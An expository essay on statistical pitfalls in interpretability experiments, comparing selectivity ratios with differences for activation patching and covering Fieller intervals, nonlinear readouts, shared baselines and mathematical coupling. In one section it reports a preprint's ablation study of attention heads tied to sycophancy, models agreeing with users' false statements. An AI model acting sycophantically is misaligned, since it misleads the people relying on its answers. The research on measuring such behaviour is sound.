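Some papers define selectivity as a difference rather than a ratio. In work on probes, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word a random label and trained a second probe to predict it. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The corresponding ratios would be 1.37 and 1.05. On another task the network did slightly better on the random labels, so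 its selectivity was −0.7. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the same definition. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), a preprint on adding directions to activations, also subtracts the effect of matched random directions.

### One patch, three denominators

A ratio depends on the control as much as on the patch. The table adds two invented controls to the example.

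| Control | C | T/C | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-variable donor | 0.10 | 12 | Changing the inner sum with changing only its surroundings |
| Copied digits only | 0.80 | 1.5 | The whole patch with the part that carries the donor's digits |
| Random direction of equal length | 0.02 | 60 | The patch with an arbitrary disturbance |

The largest ratio is the weakest evidence for an inner sum, because a copied digit would also have a much larger effect than a random direction. The smallest ratio is a serious concern, because the copied digits alone produce two thirds of the effect. Ranking a study that reports a ratio of 60 above one that reports 12 would therefore favor the study with the easier control.

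When the control is an equal-answer donor such as (2+3)+4=9, the inner-sum hypothesis predicts a selectivity ratio near 1 rather than a large one, because this donor should move the recipient towards 7 about as much as the main donor does. A large ratio therefore counts against the hypothesis. If the control's readout is zero by construction, as with LD(9,9), there is no ratio to interpret.

The difference T−C also depends on the control. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), a preprint that measures effects relative to random directions, notes that choosing another family of controls shifts every effect by a constant. It adds that ratios carry over, but the table shows that T/C does not. A comparison of two patches with a common control does carry over, because C cancels: (T₁−C) − (T₂−C) = T₁−T₂ and (T₁/C)/(T₂/C) = T₁/T₂.

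### When the control effect could be zero

If C were 0.05 instead of 0.10, the ratio would double to 24, while the difference would rise only from 1.10 to 1.15. At C = 0.01, the ratio would be 120 and the difference 1.19. A same-variable donor is supposed to have no effect, so the better this control works, the less stable the ratio becomes.

To see how uncertain the 12 is, suppose that C has a standard error of 0.06 and T one of 0.10, with independent errors. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.87 to 1.33. For the ratio, Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for experimental scientists, recommends Fieller's method. If the true ratio is ρ, then T − ρC should be zero apart from sampling error. The interval consists of every ρ for which it is close enough to zero:

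$$(T-\rho C)^2 \le t^2\left(s_T^2 - 2\rho\, s_{TC} + \rho^2 s_C^2\right)$$

Here s_T and s_C are the standard errors, s_TC is the covariance of the two averages, and t is 1.96 for a 95% interval in large samples. The covariance matters when both patches use the same recipients, because an unusually sensitive recipient can raise both effects.

The interval has two finite ends only if C differs significantly from zero, meaning |C|/s_C exceeds t. Here |C|/s_C is 0.10/0.06 = 1.67, which is too small, so solving the inequality gives every value above 5.4 and every value below −68. This happens because T/C grows without limit as C shrinks towards zero, then becomes a large negative number once C passes zero. The data therefore show that the ratio is at least 5.4 or that the control has a slight effect in the opposite direction. If T were also close to zero, the interval could contain every number.

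With four times as many pairs, the standard error of C would fall to about 0.03. If T's standard error stayed at 0.10, the interval would run from 7.3 to 29.4, which is finite but still wide.

Using a method that always gives finite limits doesn't solve the problem. Franz cites a theorem that the coverage of any such method can fall arbitrarily far below the stated level. This applies to the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the prompts many times and takes percentiles of the resulting ratios. In one published dataset that Franz reanalysed, where the denominator was only just significant, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while every other method he applied gave an upper limit below 10. A bootstrap by Hwang avoids the difficulty by resampling the test statistic behind Fieller's inequality, and it can also give unbounded intervals.

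As a rule of thumb, Franz accepts the ordinary bootstrap if the standard error of the denominator is below a third of its mean, which for C = 0.10 means below 0.033. Publishing only the ratios with finite Fieller intervals can make the coverage of the published intervals arbitrarily low. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) gives a related result without assuming normally distributed averages. Its finite intervals are valid only up to a confidence level that rises with the sample size.

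Inverting the ratio often helps. In the example, C/T is 0.083, with a Fieller interval from −0.015 to 0.186, so the control effect is between −1.5% and 19% of the patch effect. This is equivalent to T/C being above 5.4 or below −68, but the interval for C/T is finite because T is far from zero.

### Averaging before or after dividing

With several prompt pairs, the researcher can divide each pair's effects and average the ratios, or average the effects first and divide once. For two pairs with (T, C) = (1, 0.1) and (1, 1.9), the results are

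$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{0.1}+\frac{1}{1.9}\right)=5.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(1+1)/2}{(0.1+1.9)/2}=1.$$

The first number makes the patch look five times as effective as the control, although the two have the same average effect. Almost all of that number comes from the pair in which the control happened to have little effect. Differences don't have this problem, because the average of the two differences, 0.9 and −0.9, is 0, the same as the difference between the averages.

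The studies Franz reviewed usually averaged individual ratios. In his simulations, these averages were biased, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards. Larger samples made their confidence intervals less reliable because the intervals shrank around a biased value. Discarding the most extreme ratios reduced the scatter but not the bias. In the worst case, where T and C are independent normal variables with mean zero, the average of any number of ratios is as variable as a single ratio.

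Averaging the ratios can be justified if no denominator is near zero and the numerator varies more where the denominator is large. Control effects rarely meet the first condition, because a good control has an effect of about zero on most prompts.

Another common shortcut is to divide each prompt's T by the overall average of C. This gives the ratio of means but ignores the uncertainty in C's average. In the example above, the standard error would be 0.10/0.10 = 1 and the interval would run from 10 to 14, although the data are compatible with any ratio above 5.4.

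### The same shift on different scales

A selectivity ratio depends on the readout, even though it has no units. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference by 2 moves a probability from 0.01 to 0.07, or from 0.50 to 0.88. If the main patch started from 0.50 and the control from 0.01, and both raised the logit difference by 2, the selectivity ratio would be 6.4 measured in probability but 1 measured in logit difference.

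Using the same recipients for both patches removes that error but not the dependence on the starting point. In the next table the main patch always adds 4 to the logit difference and the control adds 2.

| Readout | T/C from 0.01 | T/C from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Log-probability | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Probability | 5.8 | 1.3 |

When effects are measured in probability, the ratio is high if the answer starts out unlikely, because the control leaves it on the flat part of the curve while the main patch moves it to the steep part, and low if the answer starts at 0.50, because neither patch can raise the probability above 1. The difference in probability also falls, from 0.29 to 0.10. Ratios of 5.8 in one paper and 1.3 in another could therefore come from the same pair of patches.

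### A 117-fold ratio with a small margin

The choice between a ratio and a difference changes which model ranks first in the preprint *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026). The preprint studies sycophancy, defined here as a model's tendency to agree with a user's false statement. Pandey looked for attention heads that respond strongly both when a user asserts something false and when the model judges an isolated false statement. He then set the outputs of these shared heads to zero and measured the change in a logit difference. This is an ablation rather than a patch, because no activation comes from a donor, but the comparison with a control works the same way.

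The main control zeroes randomly chosen heads whose output matrices have the same norms as those of the shared heads. A second control zeroes an equal number of random heads without matching the norms. The last column of the table gives the shared heads' effect divided by the second control's effect, calculated from Pandey's rounded figures.

| Model | Shared heads (T) | Norm-matched heads (C) | T−C | T/C | Random heads | T/random |
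|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 | −1.62 | 117 | −0.15 | 11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.60 | 0.17 | 4.44 | 27 | 0.03 | 153 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.91 | 0.61 | 3.30 | 6.4 | 0.22 | 18 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8.47 | 2.98 | 5.49 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 45 |
| Phi-4 | 0.99 | −0.56 | 1.55 | opposite signs | – | – |

Qwen3-8B has by far the highest ratio, 117, but its margin is only 1.62 in size. Mixtral has the largest margin, 5.49, with a ratio of 2.8. Qwen's ratio depends on a very small control effect, which is reported as 0.01 but must have been about 0.014 before rounding, since 1.64/0.01 would give 164. Qwen's other random heads had an effect of 0.15, which suggests that a different draw of control heads could easily have given a ratio nearer 11. If every model's ratio is recalculated using its other random heads, Qwen drops from first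 place to last and Llama leads with about 153. Pandey gives no confidence intervals for these effects, so it is unclear whether Mistral's margin of 0.15 differs from zero.

The same preprint contains still larger ratios. Pandey used path patching, which changes only the signal along one connection, to compare connections from shared heads with those from other heads. The ratio was 2,248 for sycophancy in Llama-3.3-70B, with a bootstrap interval of 1,252 to 4,832, and 6 for instructed lying in the same model. In Phi-4, the shared heads restored 90 to 102% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, and the ratio for instructed lying was 540. The other heads must therefore have restored roughly 0.2%. If they had restored 0.4%, the ratio would have halved without changing the conclusion about the shared heads.

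Pandey does warn about small denominators in another experiment, which removed all attention heads and then restored the shared ones. Restoring a single head in Phi-4 raised sycophantic agreement from 1% to 41%, or 41 times its normal rate. In Gemma-2-9B, the peak was only 7.9 times the normal rate, but the rise was larger, from 10% to 79%. Phi-4's normal rate comes from one sycophantic answer in 100 prompts, and a second would have cut the ratio to about 20. Pandey recommends reporting the change in percentage points as the main result. That advice would also suit the norm-matched comparison, where the ratios are just as sensitive to small denominators.

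### Signs, clipping and floors

Qwen's ratio is positive because both of its effects are negative. Zeroing the shared heads raised sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B from 28% to 81%, but lowered it in Qwen3-8B by 61 percentage points. The heads affect sycophancy in both models but in opposite directions, which a list of ratios would not show.

In Phi-4 the shared heads' effect is 0.99 and the control's is −0.56. Pandey concludes from the opposite signs that the size of the heads' outputs can't explain the result, which is reasonable if size alone would push every model the same way. But the margin of 1.55 is larger than the shared heads' own effect, because subtracting a negative number adds to it. In absolute size, the shared heads' effect exceeds the control's by only 0.43. The share can't be interpreted here, since 0.99/(0.99−0.56) is 230%.

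Some scores prevent such results by replacing negative effects with zero and setting a minimum for the denominator. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, a preprint, do both in a test of whether models use their chain of thought, the reasoning text before the answer. They replace the activations at the positions of that text with activations from a run without it. T is the resulting drop in the log-probability of a reference answer. C is the average drop when they patch equally many random positions outside the reasoning text. Any drop below zero counts as zero, and the score at each layer is

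$$\mathrm{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\,T-C)}{\max(T+C,\;0.001)},$$

or 0 if T+C is below 0.0001. These two floors are meant to keep noise from producing high scores, but they are very low. A drop of 0.001 nats, which takes a probability of 0.5000 to 0.4995, scores a perfect 1 if the control drop is zero. A drop of 2 nats against a control drop of 1 scores 0.33.

Replacing negative effects with zero also biases the score upward. Suppose neither patch has any real effect and noise raises or lowers each log-probability equally often. With one control draw per prompt, a quarter of the prompts would have a positive T and a negative C. Clipping sets that C to zero, so if T is at least 0.001 on all of these prompts, they all score 1 and the average score is at least 0.25, even though there is no real effect. Averaging the control over several draws, as the preprint does, makes this case rarer but doesn't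 eliminate the bias, because the score can never be negative.

The preprint nevertheless counts a layer as active if its average score is above zero, so one prompt can be enough. Qwen3-8B has an average score of 0.0014 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and its only active layer is layer 33. Twenty questions and 36 layers give 720 scores, so one score of 1 and 719 zeros would produce that average (1/720 ≈ 0.0014). A score of 1 doesn't show whether the drop behind it was 0.001 nats or 3 nats. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also list the two drops among the quantities to report, and those values would show how large it was.

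A floor affects a plain ratio even more directly. When C = 0, the ratio is T divided by whatever floor the researcher chose. With T = 1.20, a floor of 0.01 gives a ratio of 120 and a floor of 0.001 gives 1,200.

### What speaks for a ratio

Ratios are useful because models differ in how strongly their logits respond to any intervention. Suppose one model has T = 1.2 and C = 0.3, and another produces logits twice as large throughout, with T = 2.4 and C = 0.6. The ratio is 4 in both, but the difference doubles from 0.9 to 1.8 only because the logits are larger. Mixtral's margin of 5.49 may partly reflect this kind of general sensitivity, since its norm-matched heads alone moved the output by 2.98.

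For a similar reason, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses as its main readout the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the average change over all four options. An absolute measure would single out only components with large effects.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), a preprint, recommends ratios for a different reason. It first compared a full patch and a restricted patch by whether each had a detectable effect. Only one did, which suggested a difference in kind. When the preprint used a ratio instead and increased the number of cases from 11 to 23, the restricted patch turned out simply to have a smaller effect than the full patch. The full patch's effect is large enough to be a safe denominator. A random patch's effect could be near zero, so for that comparison the preprint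 reports a difference instead, 0.031 with an interval of 0.020 to 0.043.

Dividing the difference by the spread of the control effects also removes the units, and it works even when the average control effect is zero. The preprint on risk-taking does this with eight random directions as controls. An effect counts only if it lies more than 3.5 standard deviations from the controls' average, in the intended direction. This score measures how unusual an effect is compared with the controls, so a tiny effect can score highly if the control effects hardly vary.

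### Differences assume that effects add

Subtracting C isolates the candidate variable's contribution only if the patch effect is the sum of that contribution and the disturbance the control measures. With a nonlinear readout such as probability, this assumption fails even in simple cases. In the earlier table, suppose the disturbance adds 2 to the logit difference and the inner sum adds another 2. If the probability starts at 0.50, either one alone would raise it by 0.38, but together they raise it by 0.48. Subtracting the control leaves 0.10 for the inner sum, about a quarter of its effect alone.

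Logits avoid this particular curve, but later layers can also combine effects in non-additive ways. In the preprint *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured this for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 prompt pairs. They compared both directions of patching for each head and defined the interaction as

$$\mathrm{INT} = \left(Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}}\right) - \left(Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}\right),$$

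where Y is the logit difference in each run. If the head's contribution simply added to everything else, both brackets would be equal and INT would be zero. For one head that copies names, restoring its clean activation in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting it in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. INT is therefore −2.281. The head ranks first of 144 by one measure and twelfth by the other, so a main patch in one direction and a control in the other wouldn't be comparable.

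Subtracting one patching effect from another can underestimate the effect of a group of heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched corrupted activations into the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as the circuit for this task, the components that carry it out together, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. It fell by 1.44 when they patched the other 118 heads, and by 3.68 when they patched all 144. A researcher who had only the last two numbers and subtracted them would attribute 2.24 to the circuit, less than half of its measured effect. The subtraction fails because the other heads push the model towards the correct name while the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name once the circuit is patched.

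These interactions also affect a ratio, since it is calculated from the same T and C. A ratio would be the right summary if the disturbance multiplied the variable's effect, and a difference would be right if the disturbance added to it, but we can't tell from either number which is the case.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show when additivity is a reasonable approximation. The size of INT is at most the product of three quantities: how far the patch moves the head's output, how far the change of prompt moves everything that bypasses the head, and the curvature of the later layers' response. INT vanishes if the later layers respond linearly over the relevant range, and it tends to be small for similar prompts. When the two prompts differed only in a singular or plural word, patching in the two directions gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2 small's heads, with a rank correlation of 0.996.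 On name-completion prompts that differed more, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

A difference is therefore easier to interpret when the donors are close to the recipient. When the main and control patches act on different components, the researcher can also test additivity directly by applying both patches at once and comparing their joint effect with T+C.

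## When numerator and denominator share a measurement

A patch effect T and a control effect C usually share a measurement. Most researchers calculate both by subtracting the same unpatched score, so an error in that score changes both. In other ratios, the two effects share a patched run, a probability or a set of successes. The table shows four forms for the recipient (3+4)+2=9, where the main patch should change the answer to 7.

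| Shared measurement | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched baseline | Subtract the recipient's original score from both patched scores | A baseline error shifts T and C by the same amount |
| One patched run | Divide the rise of 7 by the fall of 9 after a single patch | Neither number comes from a control |
| The patched score | Divide the fall in p(9) by what remains of p(9) | The ratio grows without limit as p(9) approaches zero |
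| A success that counts twice | Count a 7 as both the predicted answer and the donor's answer | The ratio moves towards 1 |

These problems can arise even when the control effect is clearly different from zero, so they are separate from the problem of small denominators that make Fieller's interval unbounded.

### One baseline in both effects

Suppose the true effects are 1.0 and 0.5 logits, so the true ratio is 2. If the researcher's baseline is too high by e, both measured effects are too small by e:

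$$\frac{1.0-e}{0.5-e} = 1+\frac{0.5}{0.5-e}$$

| Baseline error | T | C | T/C | T−C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| +0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The difference is correct in every row, but the ratio is wrong in two of them, at 1.6 and 3.5. The measurement errors in those two rows are equally large, but they shift the ratio by different amounts, so averaging the two ratios gives about 2.6 instead of the correct value.

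A shared error cannot change which effect is larger. As long as both measured effects are positive, the ratio is above 1 exactly when T exceeds C, so a threshold of 1 is safer than one of 2 or 10. The preprint *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recommends a comparison of this kind for patches along trained directions, because training can find directions that have an effect even in a network that has learned nothing. It divides the effect of the trained direction by the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, and recommends reporting an interval for the whole-activation effect. A ratio above 1 indicates that the excess comes from the method, but a ratio below 1 is not evidence against the method, because the patched place may need another region to produce its full effect.

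Sathyanarayanan and colleagues score chain-of-thought reasoning with (T−C)/(T+C), apart from floors and clipping. T and C are both drops in log-probability from the same baseline, so a baseline that is too high makes both larger. The baseline cancels in the numerator but enters the denominator twice. If the true drops are T = 1.0 and C = 0.5, the score is 0.33, but it falls to 0.24 if the baseline is 0.3 too high and rises to 0.56 if it is 0.3 too low.

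Normalised recovery also has the recipient's unpatched score in both its numerator and its denominator. Two preprints use this measure: *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), on how models adapt to a user's expertise, and *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), on prefixes that change a model's answers to syllogisms. An error in the unpatched score distorts small recoveries more than recoveries near 1. Suppose the logit difference is −6 in the recipient run and +6 in the donor run. A patch that reaches +6 has a recovery of 1, whatever the error in the recipient's score. A patch that reaches −5 has a recovery of 0.08, but if the researcher measures the recipient at −5 instead of −6, the calculated recovery is 0.

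*Encoded Early, Used Late* excludes the 20.1% of layer and conversation-turn combinations where the two unpatched scores differ by less than 0.05. This prevents the most extreme values, but the average then describes only the combinations where the readout distinguished the two conditions.

### Where baseline error comes from

A forward pass on a fixed prompt gives the same logits every time, apart from rounding, so a baseline read from the logits on one fixed set of prompts has no sampling error.

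The problem is clearest with sampled text. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40% without a patch, 55% with the main patch and 45% with the control, so the ratio is 15/5 = 3. A baseline estimated from 50 generations has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Overestimating the baseline by only 3 points raises the ratio to 12/2 = 6, and underestimating it by 3 points lowers the ratio to 18/8 = 2.25. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, avoids this sampling error. The preprint *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses it so that any change in the answer must come from the patch.

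A subtler error arises when the sampled recipients happen to start from a score 0.3 higher than is usual for their kind. If the control patch adds 0.5 to any starting score, C is still correct. But if the main patch produces the same final score regardless of the starting score, T is 0.3 too small. With the true effects from the table, the ratio becomes 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and the difference is wrong too, at 0.2. Subtraction corrects for errors in measuring the baseline, but not for an unrepresentative set of prompts.

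The numerator and denominator can also share a donor. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* inserts an activation from the same donor prompt into a scenario where the constraint applies and one where it doesn't. If an unusually strong donor raises both effects by 20%, T/C stays at 2 while T−C grows from 0.5 to 0.6. A ratio is therefore the better choice when an error multiplies both effects, as it is when logit scale differs between models.

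### One run scored on two answers

A researcher can score a single patched run twice, once for the answer the patch should produce and once for the answer it should remove. The preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested small models on two-step questions, such as one whose intermediate answer is Simba and whose final answer is Scar. The researchers then patched in the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone. The intermediate answer's logit rose by a median of 4.1, and the final answer's logit fell by 3.7.

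Dividing 4.1 by 3.7 would not give a selectivity ratio, because both numbers describe the same patch. It is more useful to compare the patch with zeroing the activations of a second group of neurons. Zeroing lowered the final answer's logit by 5.4 and raised the intermediate answer's by 2.7. These figures are medians, which don't add exactly, but the gap between the two answers shifted by roughly 8 logits in both cases, even though zeroing supplies no content from a donor. The researchers therefore attribute part of the patch's effect to disruption and don't claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate answer.

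Shares of answers depend on each other even more closely. Darade and Thorat also patched their digit-position route in layer 1 only, using donors that differed from the recipient in D. In their three networks, 81%, 79% and 43% of outputs matched the donor's answer, and 14%, 17% and 45% matched the recipient's. The donor-to-recipient ratios are 6.0, 4.8 and 0.95. If every output matched one or the other, each ratio would equal p/(1−p), where p is the donor's share, and would add no information to p. Only 4 to 12% of outputs matched neither. The two shares show how often the transfer succeeded, but a control still needs its own patched run.

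An outcome can also count as a success for both the main hypothesis and the control, as in the 8 of 60 pairs that *Gathered, Not Admitted* excluded. Suppose the patch gives the predicted symbol in 30 of the other 52 pairs and the donor's answer in 4, a ratio of 7.5. If the eight excluded pairs were kept and all succeeded, they would count in both the numerator and the denominator, and the ratio would fall to 38/12, or about 3.2. In a two-value design, every pair has this overlap, so the ratio is 1 whether the model copies or computes.

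A related error is to score the main patch and its control on different outcomes that have similar names. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a preprint on models that process images and text, a self-patch preserved the model's original answer in all 128 trials, but that answer was correct in only 112. The other 16 answers were already wrong before the patch. Scoring the main patch on preserved answers and the control on correct ones would show a 12.5-percentage-point effect where there was none.

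### A score divided by its own result

The published score with the most extreme behaviour puts the patched probability in the denominator. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, a preprint, patched two language models on grade-school maths problems. The donor run writes out a step-by-step solution, and the recipient run gets the same problem with an instruction to give only the answer. They moved the activation of one token of the solution to the last position of the recipient's prompt. If p is the probability of the recipient's original answer before the patch and p′ its probability afterwards, the patch effect is

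$$\mathrm{PE}=\frac{p-p'}{p'}=\frac{p}{p'}-1.$$

The table starts from p = 0.9.

| p′ | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability | PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 9 |
| 0.009 | 0.891 | 4.61 | 99 |

Between the last two rows, p′ falls by 8 percentage points and the score rises from 9 to 99. Small errors in p′ can also change the score a lot. If p′ is 0.006 instead of 0.009, PE is 149 instead of 99. An average of raw scores would mostly reflect the few patches that came closest to eliminating the original answer.

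Mehrafarin and colleagues note that PE has no upper limit and plot its logarithm. This helps with large values, but the logarithm tends to minus infinity as the effect approaches zero and is undefined when a patch makes the original answer more likely. The logarithm of 1+PE avoids both problems because it equals log p − log p′, the drop in log-probability.

The score also measures only how far the model moves away from its original answer. Without written reasoning, the Llama model in the study solved 8.7% of the problems, so most patches with a high PE moved it away from a wrong answer, but not necessarily towards the right one. For their main results, the researchers instead use the share of patches that produce the correct answer, which has no such denominator. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which adopts their patching setup, labels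 each patch only as right or wrong.

Their random-vector control also shares a measurement, though less visibly. They took about 65,000 patches that had already produced the correct answer and replaced each activation with a random vector of equal length, and 20.7% still succeeded. The main patches have a 100% success rate here only because the researchers selected them for success, so 100/20.7 = 4.8 is not a selectivity ratio. Over all patches, the real activations succeeded in 20 to 31% of cases, depending on the layers. The researchers left out failed patches because noise could turn some of them into successes by chance, but a control has to count those chance successes. A fair comparison would use random vectors at every place the main experiment patched.

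### Pearson's ratios and the falling curve

Karl Pearson described the general problem in 1897. If x, y and z are unrelated but vary by the same proportion of their means, x/z and y/z have a correlation of about 0.5, as Tu explains in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (2016). Write each variable as its mean times 1+a, 1+b and 1+c, where a, b and c are small random deviations. Then x/z is roughly proportional to 1+a−c, and y/z to 1+b−c. Both contain −c, so both are high when z is low. If V is a variable's standard deviation divided by its mean, the correlation is

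$$\mathrm{corr}\left(\frac{x}{z},\frac{y}{z}\right)\approx\frac{V_z^2}{\sqrt{(V_x^2+V_z^2)(V_y^2+V_z^2)}},$$

which is ½ when all three are equal. In a patching study, x and y could be the effects of patching two attention heads and z a common control effect. Prompts on which one head looked selective would then tend to be prompts on which the other did, even if the two heads' effects were unrelated.

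The same arithmetic affects a plot of T/C against C. When C is high by chance, T/C is low, because C is its denominator. If r is the correlation between T and C, the expected correlation in the plot is

$$\mathrm{corr}\left(C,\frac{T}{C}\right)\approx\frac{r\,V_T-V_C}{\sqrt{V_T^2+V_C^2-2r\,V_TV_C}}.$$

For unrelated T and C with equal relative variation, this is −1/√2, or −0.71. An invented example with four layers shows the curve.

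| Layer | C | T | T/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 12 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The curve falls with depth because C rises, while T has no clear trend, so it would be misleading to report that the patch is most selective in early layers and loses selectivity with depth.

Tu gives a medical example in which researchers studied the ratio of aldosterone to renin activity, two hormone-related measurements. The two were weakly correlated, at about 0.22, but the ratio had a correlation of about −0.84 with renin. The researchers concluded that the ratio was not independent of renin. By the formula above, this result would only require renin to vary about 1.7 times as much as aldosterone, each relative to its mean.

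Pearson's approximation requires nonzero means and small relative variation. A good control effect is close to zero, so it meets neither condition. A simulation is more reliable than the formula here.

### What coupled quantities can still show

Statisticians call this mathematical coupling, which occurs when a researcher correlates two variables and one contains all or part of the other. *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs* (Berrie, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) points out that such correlations accurately describe the data. But it is a mistake to give them a causal explanation when the arithmetic is enough to explain them.

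A dispute over stroke recovery shows how to go further. According to the proportional recovery rule, most patients regain a fixed share, about 70%, of the movement they could regain. Early support for the rule came partly from correlations between patients' initial scores and their later improvement. Critics objected that improvement is the later score minus the initial one, so the shared initial score could itself produce a strong correlation, an effect called coupling. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, reply that researchers should test the correlation against the value that coupling alone would produce. They generated four datasets, and the last column here gives the correlation that theory predicts for each.

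| Correlation of first and second score | Variance of second score / first | Correlation of first score with change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.71 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.22 |
| 0 | 0.16 | −0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | −0.96 |

The first row is the standard case of coupling, so the right null value there is −0.71, not zero. In the third row, the first score still doesn't predict the second, but the scores have moved closer together, which can happen only if patients with extreme scores changed more. Goldsmith and colleagues therefore prefer to examine the variance ratio directly. A ratio other than 1 isn't an artefact of coupling, but it doesn't prove the recovery rule, because a ceiling on the scale can also compress the scores.

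The same applies to a recipient's scores before and after a patch. A late patch that replaces the recipient's result with the donor's makes the second score unrelated to the first. If donors and recipients are similar prompts, the patch's effect will have a correlation of −0.71 with the baseline. This correlation does not show that the patch acts specifically on high-scoring prompts. If the patched scores were much less spread out than the original ones, the patch would have affected high and low scores differently, and the researcher could look for the cause, such as the ceiling of zero on log-probabilities.

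Testing against the wrong null value can reverse a conclusion. Tu re-examined 47 dental defects in which deeper gum pockets seemed to shrink by a larger percentage, with a correlation of 0.354 that differed significantly from zero. If the percentage reduction were unrelated to depth, coupling would produce a correlation of about 0.63. The observed correlation was significantly lower, which suggests that deeper pockets shrank by a smaller percentage.

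### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Difference T−C | Error in a shared baseline | Dependence on the scale of the logits |
| Frozen denominator | Changes in the ratio that come from the denominator | Any error in the frozen value |
| Separate prompt halves | Chance errors common to T and C | Instability when C is small |
| Permutation or simulated null | Comparison with the wrong null value | Dependence on the null chosen |

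A shared baseline helps when the measure is a difference. T−C equals the main patched score minus the control patched score, so the baseline cancels. Using the same recipients for both patches also removes variation between prompts. Suppose T and C each have a standard deviation of 1.0 across prompts and a correlation of 0.8. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of √(1+1−1.6) = 0.63. With separate prompts for the two patches, the standard deviation is 1.41, and the experiment needs five times as many prompts for the same precision.

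*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026, preprint) reports a case where this cancellation mattered. It studies model merging, which adds the weight changes from several fine-tuned versions of a model to the original. Zhu measured the interference arising between these changes in each layer and found that 75 to 90% of the apparent interference was rounding error from low-precision arithmetic. The rounding error was about the same in each condition, so the differences between conditions remained.

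Zhu also used a frozen denominator. At the output, interference is the average divergence between the merged model's predictions and the predictions expected if the separate changes simply added up. Dividing it by I₀, the average size of the separate changes' own effects, gives a ratio. To test a patch, Zhu compares the interference J before and after it but keeps the unpatched denominator in both terms:

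$$D=\frac{J_{\text{before}}}{I_0}-\frac{J_{\text{after}}}{I_0}$$

Suppose a patch halves the interference from 0.06 to 0.03 but also halves the denominator from 0.60 to 0.30. A recalculated ratio would stay at 0.10 and would not show the effect. With the denominator frozen at 0.60, the ratio falls from 0.10 to 0.05, so D is 0.05.

Freezing the denominator within each condition doesn't make different conditions comparable. In Zhu's experiments, placing prompts in an instruction template kept the denominator within 1% while the interference grew 111-fold between merging two tasks and merging six. The same template therefore lowered the ratio for two tasks and raised it for six. Zhu concludes that differences in this ratio between conditions mostly reflect the denominator. For T/C, a researcher can freeze C at its average over all layers, which turns the falling curve into a plot of T. An error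 in that average scales every value by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

If T and its baseline come from one half of the prompts and C and its baseline from the other, the same chance errors no longer affect both numerator and denominator, but the ratio can become less stable. In the worked case, opposite baseline errors of 0.3 give either 0.7/0.8 = 0.9 or 1.3/0.2 = 6.5, a wider range than the 1.6 to 3.5 with a shared baseline. The difference between the two effects also becomes noisier, because the baselines no longer cancel.

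A researcher can plot T/C from one half against C from the other, so that a chance error in C doesn't enter both axes. If C really rises with depth, as in the four-layer example, the curve will still fall. Splitting also lets researchers choose the best layer in one half and measure its effect in the other. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a preprint on words whose definition in the prompt conflicts with their usual meaning, repeated its held-out validation over 200 splits.

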